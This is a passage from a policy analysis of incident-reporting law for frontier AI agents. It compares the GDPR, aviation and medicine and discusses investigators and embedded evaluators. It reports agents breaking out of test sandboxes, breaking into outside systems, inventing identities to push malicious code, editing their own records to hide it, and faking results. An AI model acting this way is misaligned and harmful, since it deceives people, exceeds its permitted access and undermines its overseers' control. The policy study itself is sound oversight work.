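A broad trigger might bring an authority more trivial reports than it can handle. The GDPR is the best test of this worry, because it has a low reporting threshold and covers almost every organisation in Europe. The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 363 breach notices a day across Europe in the year to January 2025. In the first months after the law took effect in 2018, the UK regulator received about 500 calls a week on its breach line. About a third came from organisations that decided, after talking to the regulator's staff, that they had nothing to report. Organisations did over-report, but a phone call resolved many of these cases.

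Frontier AI involves far fewer companies. Parnes counted fewer than two disclosed incidents a week between July and October, and his higher estimate of the true total is about five a week. Compulsory reporting of near misses would raise the number, perhaps a great deal, since these counts include only what companies found and chose to publish. Even so, a small office could probably read short notices about serious events. For minor events, Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports, in which a company could combine and anonymise many of them.

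Experience in medicine suggests that too few reports may be the bigger danger. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department compared patients' records with hospitals' internal incident reports and found that the hospitals' systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed patients. Staff did not consider 61% of the events reportable, and did not report another 25% that they normally would have.

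So the main problem in those hospitals was that staff did not recognise what they were supposed to report, rather than that they hid it. Something similar happened at OpenAI in June, when on-call staff found agents using a message board and advised that the test could continue. Concrete examples in a law, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sealed test, would help such staff more than a phrase like "materially increased catastrophic risk".

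AI developers have an advantage over hospitals because they can search their transcripts automatically. But a company that finds nothing has nothing to report, which gives it a motive not to search. Arnold and Llerena propose legal minimum standards to address the same problem in risk assessments, and compulsory monitoring would set a minimum standard for reviewing these logs.

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires operators to report a major cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Congress left the agency CISA to specify who and what the law covers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, June 2026) noted that there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. The paper predicts that the term "critical safety incident" will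 raise the same difficulty.

This complicates Arnold and Llerena's recommendation that regulators have authority to refine the reporting rules. Flexibility is valuable when agents change quickly, but a law may have no effect for years if an agency must first define its central term. Congress could avoid this delay by writing a short list of reportable events into the statute, effective immediately, and letting the agency expand or narrow it later.

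The cost of compliance seems manageable. In 2024 CISA estimated that its proposed rules would cost industry about $1.4 billion over 11 years, or about $4,400 for each of roughly 316,000 organisations. Frontier developers would pay more because they have far more records to search. But they are among the richest companies covered by any reporting law, and OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily began such searches in July. The burden would be heavier for smaller companies that deploy agents, which is a reason to ask less of them.

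### Safe harbour

GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbours to encourage early and honest reporting. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* likewise suggests shielding companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith. This gives a company a reason to keep reporting after its first embarrassing incident, though the deposit would have to be very large to influence OpenAI or Google.

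Existing laws protect organisations that report incidents to different degrees. The 2022 Act on critical infrastructure bars regulators from taking action against a company based on information obtained solely through its report, and keeps the report out of evidence in court. The GDPR offers less protection, since a regulator deciding on a fine only has to take into account whether the organisation came forward. German law adds a stronger safeguard, under which authorities need the organisation's consent to use its breach notice in proceedings to fine it.

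A safe harbour for agent incidents should protect the report without excusing the incident, as the Australian committee's plan would. It should apply only if the company reports promptly and tells those affected. OpenAI would have qualified in the Hugging Face case, at least for the break-in. It would have lost protection in the Medicare case by waiting 29 days, and that risk would have given its lawyers a reason to favour faster reporting.

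Nobody has tried such protection on agent incidents, so there is little direct evidence that it makes AI companies more candid. A pilot is a sensible way to start. It could also show whether the main risk is real, that companies would use early reports to put damaging facts beyond a regulator's reach.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares nine safety-critical industries and discusses both compulsory thresholds and voluntary channels. Dixon and Frase (2024) favour combining the two in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. For agents, a law could require reports of unauthorised access and serious evasion, and protect voluntary reports of smaller near misses. Fear of punishment would then deter fewer of these voluntary reports, which are hard to compel by law.

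### A short notice first, a full account later

If companies have only one deadline for reporting an incident, a short one will make them report before they understand what happened, while a long one will leave victims exposed during the investigation. Lawmakers can avoid most of this trade-off with a two-stage system, in which companies send a brief notice at once and an explanation later.

The GDPR already works this way. An organisation that cannot supply everything within 72 hours may send the rest in phases, without further undue delay. The 2022 Act also requires companies to update their reports when they learn something substantial. The EU's Code of Practice for AI models goes further by setting deadlines for the updates and the final report.

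Arnold and Llerena recommend a simple first notice when a fuller report would interfere with containing an incident. The full report could follow once the incident is over or when officials ask for it. This makes their broad trigger practical, because a company can send a few sentences about an event that may turn out to be unimportant, and an official can close the case without demanding more.

They also think that events like the Hugging Face breach may allow relaxed timelines, because only the most severe incidents need a rapid response from law enforcement. That is reasonable for the full account and for reports to a distant regulator, but less convincing for notice to the affected organisation, which may have an open flaw or stolen credentials to deal with. Notice to the victim should therefore have a shorter deadline than notice to the authority, and should not wait until the developer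 has established the cause.

OpenAI now accepts much of this. In its apology to Australia it admitted, as Fischer and Presta relate, that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation. Suppose that a law had required it to warn the victim within 24 hours of discovery, notify an authority within 72 hours, and send a full account within 60 days of the first report:

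| Step | Latest date for the Medicare breach | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to Services Australia | 13 August | Emailed on 10 September |
| First notice to an authority | 15 August | None; Services Australia told the Signals Directorate on 15 September |
| Full account | 14 October | Described the access in its email, and appeared before parliament's committee on 6 October |

On that timetable OpenAI would still have had two months to check its facts, about twice as long as it took before sending the email.

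## Who should detect, receive and investigate

Most reporting laws rely on the developer to notice an incident and on a government office to read the report. None of the AI laws in force in 2026 requires an independent investigation of incidents. Several other groups could share this work, but they differ in what they can see and how free they are to speak.

### Who noticed first

| Possible detector | What it can see | Reason to look | Reason to stay quiet |
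|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Transcripts, reasoning and network records of its own agents | Fixing its models, avoiding liability | Embarrassment, lawsuits, prosecution |
| Evaluation contractor | Its own tests, often for several developers | Its reputation for sound tests | Dependence on developers for work |
| Deployer | An agent's behaviour in ordinary use | Protecting its business | Its own liability |
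| Affected organisation | Its own systems | Stopping the harm | Fear of looking insecure |
| Independent researcher | What agents leave in public, or what a company agrees to show | Publishing a discovery | Access that a company can withdraw |
| Government institute | Its own tests of several developers' models | Its public mandate | Dependence on developers for access |

Developers see the most of what their agents do. They found the Medicare breach, the false homicide tip and all four of Anthropic's break-ins by searching their own records. But OpenAI and Anthropic began those searches only after the Hugging Face break-in became public, and they might not have searched if Hugging Face hadn't noticed the intruder.

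Affected organisations have the strongest motive to detect incidents, but they do so unreliably. Hugging Face noticed its intruder within about two days, while Services Australia, the Philadelphia police and at least two of Anthropic's victims noticed nothing. Independent researchers uncovered the DseWiki and RubyGems incidents, where agents had left public traces. No deployer was the first to notice any of the incidents compared earlier, but this is weak evidence about deployers because nearly all of those incidents happened in developers' own tests.

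Contractors have a mixed record. Irregular missed the open connection behind Anthropic's break-ins. But OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the limits of a test. One partner was presumably the UK AI Security Institute, which published its own account the same day.

### The UK institute's test

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which a government body's own agents misbehaved. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. It ran seven models through 122 attempts in total. To measure the models' full capabilities, it switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and gave the agents internet access, which they needed to download tools.

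In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35:

9 ÷ 43 ≈ 21%, and 1 ÷ 35 ≈ 3%

These percentages are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, partly because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

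In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding assistants to run harmful code.

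The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no real-world harm as a result, but it acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on human vigilance.

Part of the explanation resembles what happened at OpenAI. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the task so that the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed within the rules. But in others, agents behaved the same way despite having the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving real people, because earlier models had not seemed to need such instructions.

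The agents' actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network. Within an hour of the alert, staff ended every run and isolated the machines. They told GitHub before publishing, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left and to warn the users the agents had contacted. The public learned of the incident a week after the alert and ten days after the first action, compared with 97 days for the Medicare breach.

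The quick response was partly luck. General security monitoring caught the unusual traffic, but nobody was watching the test itself, so an agent using an ordinary connection might have continued for longer. The maintainer evidently objected before the institute stopped the agent, since the agent had time to respond, but the maintainer could not have known that the code came from a government laboratory.

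AISI has promised monitoring that can block an action during a test, tighter limits on internet access, and checks that each task is solvable as intended. It is also searching past tests for similar behaviour.

### When the evaluator is the source

AI reporting laws place duties on developers and providers, so none seems to have required the institute to tell anyone. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called the lack of incident reporting "a concerning gap" in the UK's regulatory plans.

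Reports from Anthropic or OpenAI would not have filled the gap, because both companies depended on the institute for the facts and the event did not fit the legal definitions well. For example, California's clause on deception applies when a model deceives its developer, but this model tried to deceive strangers on GitHub.

AISI was open about its own incident without a legal duty to be, but another institute might keep quiet about a mistake that embarrassed its government. AISI would be a natural choice to investigate agent incidents in Britain, but it has a conflict of interest when the incident is its own, so it cannot credibly be the only investigator. It plans an independent review by METR, although they were still settling its scope in August. The review is a good precaution, but AISI chose the reviewer itself, as a company would.

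A law could avoid this gap by requiring anyone who runs a highly capable agent with reduced safeguards and internet access to report what it does outside its task. The rule would cover contractors and government institutes as well as developers. An institute should send reports about agents it runs to a different public body.

### How aviation divides the work

Three separate bodies share this work in American aviation. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which receives confidential accounts of close calls from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the rules. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and cannot punish anyone.

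The reporting system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crew. The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which understands aviation but does not regulate it, took over in 1976.

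As TinyFish explains, NASA removes identifying details before anyone else sees a report, and gives the reporter proof of filing. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reported it within ten days can usually use this proof to avoid a fine or suspension, provided the event involved no crime or accident and the pilot had no violation in the previous five years. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

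The NTSB has about 400 employees. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, because its investigators may have to criticise the FAA, which is part of that department. The board can compel companies to produce records. Manufacturers and airlines supply engineers to help investigate, but the board directs the investigation and excludes their lawyers. Its recommendations are not binding, though the FAA must answer them within 90 days. Courts cannot admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

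*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) classes frontier AI as a "security-critical" sector, along with aviation, civilian nuclear power and some life sciences research. The comparison with aviation works for the size of the possible harm, but less well for reporting. A pilot usually knows about a mistake and fears admitting it. OpenAI did not know about the Medicare breach for 54 days, so a promise of leniency would not have helped it report the breach during that time.

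The closest equivalent to the pilot is an individual engineer, such as someone on the OpenAI team that saw agents reaching the internet in May, or a contractor's employee. A confidential channel for them would be cheap to run and would not depend on their employer's willingness to report. But anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, where thousands of crews fly similar aircraft. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an unusual incident might identify the company and even the team.

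Investigators would also have different evidence from that left by a plane crash, which is hard to miss. An agent can break into a system without leaving obvious damage. The developer holds most of the records, and some agents have falsified theirs, which flight recorders do not do. In October METR warned that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect the tools that record agents' actions as critical security infrastructure. A developer may also replace a model within months, before investigators have finished with it, whereas an aircraft design may fly for decades.

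Even so, the separation of roles seems worth copying. In the United States, NIST is the nearest equivalent to NASA, because it has technical staff and does not regulate AI companies. But NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, and the FRONTIER Act would let the department suspend models and seek penalties. If NIST collected candid accounts of near misses, Congress would need to prevent the rest of the department from using them for enforcement.

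### Who should receive the reports

| Recipient | Expertise | Powers over developers | Independence | Sharing across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State emergency office, such as Cal OES | Emergencies and cybersecurity, with little on AI models | Receives reports, while the attorney general enforces | Free of federal industrial policy, but exposed to state politics | SB 53 provides for sharing with American authorities |
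| US Department of Commerce | Strong at NIST | Penalties, and suspension under the FRONTIER Act | Also promotes American business | Would need agreements |
| US security agency, such as CISA or the NSA | Strong on cyberattacks | Mostly voluntary cooperation on agent incidents | Part of the executive, and often secretive | Existing alliances with other agencies |
| EU AI Office | Specialised, but possibly short of staff | Information requests and large fines | Part of the Commission, and exposed to trade disputes | Possible under confidentiality agreements |
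| New regulator, as Australia plans | Would have to recruit or borrow it | Whatever its founding law allows | Depends on how its leaders are appointed and paid | Possible through the network of AI safety institutes |

State offices are the weakest choice for handling agent incidents that threaten national security. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to take the lead in such cases, as it did over Mythos. New York is trying a more specialised state body, DIGIT, which Matias and Zhang describe as an agency for monitoring incidents and enforcing the RAISE Act. DIGIT could be a better place to send reports than an emergency office, but it would still need a way to warn people outside New York.

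A security agency could respond quickly to a break-in, but would be less suited to handling a false police tip or a group of pricing agents. Its secrecy would also be a problem if other developers need to learn from the event. The Super Intelligence Force, which is designing the federal government's reporting system, could coordinate agencies, but it is too close to the president to hold the reports long term.

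The AI Office has the best legal powers of any body now receiving incident reports. Its weaknesses are limited capacity and exposure to trade politics, which legislation cannot easily fix. Australia's planned regulator has the advantage of starting from scratch, but hiring people who understand how agents fail may take longer than passing the law.

Agents cross borders easily, so no recipient of incident reports can work alone. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. They want the United States to use this provision. But the Act refers to the "regulatory authorities" of those countries, and the United States has no federal AI regulator, so it would first have to name a suitable counterpart.

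Even a good agreement between governments is no substitute for a direct warning from the developer to the victim.

According to the Future of Life Institute, the developers' own information-sharing agreement covers flaws in AI systems, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A model's break-in at an outside company does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The agreement could help Anthropic learn from OpenAI's mistakes, but it would not enable a public authority to intervene.

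### The case for compulsory investigation

Arnold and Llerena, quoted in Common Dreams, said that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to examine the Hugging Face break-in. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined it had OpenAI's consent. They call for a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR.

Politicians can provide some of the missing pressure. According to IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate, and asked the company to answer 16 questions by 1 October. Congress can demand documents and testimony, but it is poorly equipped to rerun a model or search a million transcripts.

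GovAI recommends that laws require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It argues that in the Hugging Face case, even a limited, voluntary investigation produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered. Even EU law requires neither an external investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers. GovAI would also require developers to plan how to fix what failed, and would have someone check that they follow the plan.

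OpenAI's repair of its package service shows why such checks are useful. Agents had taken over the service by 5 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents broke through again within a day. An outsider who asked for proof that the new service could contain the agents might have delayed the restart, and perhaps prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

METR made a similar proposal on 28 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track agent incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The researchers would need to run the models involved and analyse training data, which was outside the scope of METR's later work at OpenAI. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted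 against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

One reasonable objection is that a law would have to say which incidents are "sufficiently serious", because investigating every minor escape would waste scarce expert time. Another is that an investigator who holds transcripts and details of unreleased models becomes a target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. An official body would need stronger security than a normal research group.

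Investigators' independence is also a problem, and not only in the Hugging Face case. METR (2026) noted that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the need for good working relationships influenced METR's methods, including how strongly it resisted redactions. A legal right of access would reduce the problem because investigators would no longer depend on a company's goodwill.

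The number of qualified investigators is small but growing. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to mid-August, partly for investigating incidents. A public body could start with a small permanent staff and hire groups like METR for individual cases, as long as it chose them and set the scope of each investigation.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer for long enough to see how it trains, tests and uses its models. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give such evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators might notice incidents that a company overlooked or decided not to report.

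Anthropic has gone further in carrying out the pledge. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto their findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it removed.

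Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. The company is developing three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at that level.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | A team of six for four months |
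| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, with Hugging Face as its example, but its first assignment does not include that. Evaluators might still come across an incident, because Apollo will look for signs that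 models tried to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This restriction may protect against rumours, but it could make it hard to publish the sort of fact that matters most after an incident, such as when a team first noticed a problem.

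Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired go further, arguing that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. They may have a grievance, but they also worked closely on METR's earlier investigation and know how it was done. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill its commitments under the White House Accord, which is plausible because the Accord asked for less than Altman had promised.

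Payment and other business ties can also compromise evaluators. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will fund its work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. That rule seems right, because if Accenture angered Anthropic, it could lose other business as well as the evaluation contract.

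The research team's small size is another limit. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank examination, but Krell points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of experience with the process. Bank examiners also have a legal right of access. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security is more positive and hopes that Anthropic's approach becomes standard.

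A team of six can do more useful work by testing the systems that are supposed to detect incidents than by trying to read everything. In a three-week exercise published in October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

The published terms mainly cover what evaluators may tell the public. They do not appear to require evaluators to warn an authority or a victim.

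### Agents built on open models

Embedded evaluators and developers' logs do not help much when someone runs an agent on a downloaded open model, because the developer cannot see what the agent does. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm (a program that spreads from device to device) and adapt its strategy as it spread. Matias and Zhang consider this more worrying than the break-in at Hugging Face.

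The demonstration was research, so it does not establish that criminals are already using such worms. But a law aimed at the largest developers would probably miss one. In a memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab responding to New York's law, Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain through which an agent reaches its users. This could include the company that adapts a model, the one that builds the agent, the cloud provider that runs it, and the business that uses it.

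Each organization involved would see only part of an incident. A cloud provider might notice an agent scanning thousands of addresses without knowing what its user had asked for. The business using the agent would know the request, but perhaps not which version of the model the agent builder had used. Reports need a common identifier so that an authority can match them, and the rules should say who reports first. The business is usually the best choice, because it can stop the agent and has the instructions it was given.

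Matias and Zhang recommend shared infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, which would help the many small organisations in the chain. They also recommend strict standards for disclosing conflicts of interest. They warn that reinforcement learning can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this.

A malicious user won't report an incident, so an authority has to depend on victims, researchers and internet companies. Dixon and Frase propose a mix of compulsory and voluntary reporting that includes reports from citizens, and open models are a strong reason to include them. If DseWiki's moderator had had somewhere to send the agents' strange posts in June, an official might have connected them with other reports before researchers found them in August.

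One advantage of open models is that any investigator can download the model and rerun the incident without asking its developer, provided the deployer has kept its records.

### What the public should see

Developers and authorities need some secrecy, but public scrutiny helped considerably after the Hugging Face break-in. Arnold and Llerena note that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, quickly asked how secure the sandbox had been, what instructions the agents had received and whether there had been earlier warnings. The last question proved especially important. If an authority had kept the whole incident confidential, it would have had to think of these questions itself.

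A reasonable division would depend on the type of information and who needs it:

| Information | Affected organisation | Authority and investigators | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates, developer and model | Immediately | Immediately | Within days or weeks |
| Systems entered and flaws used | Immediately | Immediately | After repair |
| Stolen credentials | Enough to identify and cancel them | By label | No |
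| Name of the affected organisation | Already known | Immediately | With its consent, or if others need a warning |
| Transcripts and reasoning | Parts that concern its systems | In full | Redacted extracts |
| Training data and the model itself | No | Under secure conditions | No |
| Dates of discovery, notification and report | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AISI published an account and a technical report one week after its alert, while its investigation continued. Early disclosure is therefore feasible, at least for a smaller incident. Companies with many victims may need longer to contact everyone. If a flaw affects software that other organisations use, the authority should warn them before it tells the public.

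Voluntary reports of near misses deserve more protection, because people may stop sending them if each one produces a headline. An authority could publish these reports without naming the developer, much as NASA publishes pilots' reports without names. Compulsory reports of actual break-ins should normally name the developer. Otherwise customers cannot judge which companies keep their agents under control, and a company that reports honestly looks no better than one that does not.

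The public should also be able to check whether the rules are working. This would require authorities to publish at least who has filed a compulsory report and when. Publishing the date of OpenAI's report to the European Commission, for example, would have helped outsiders judge whether the company had reported on time, without exposing a flaw in anyone's systems.
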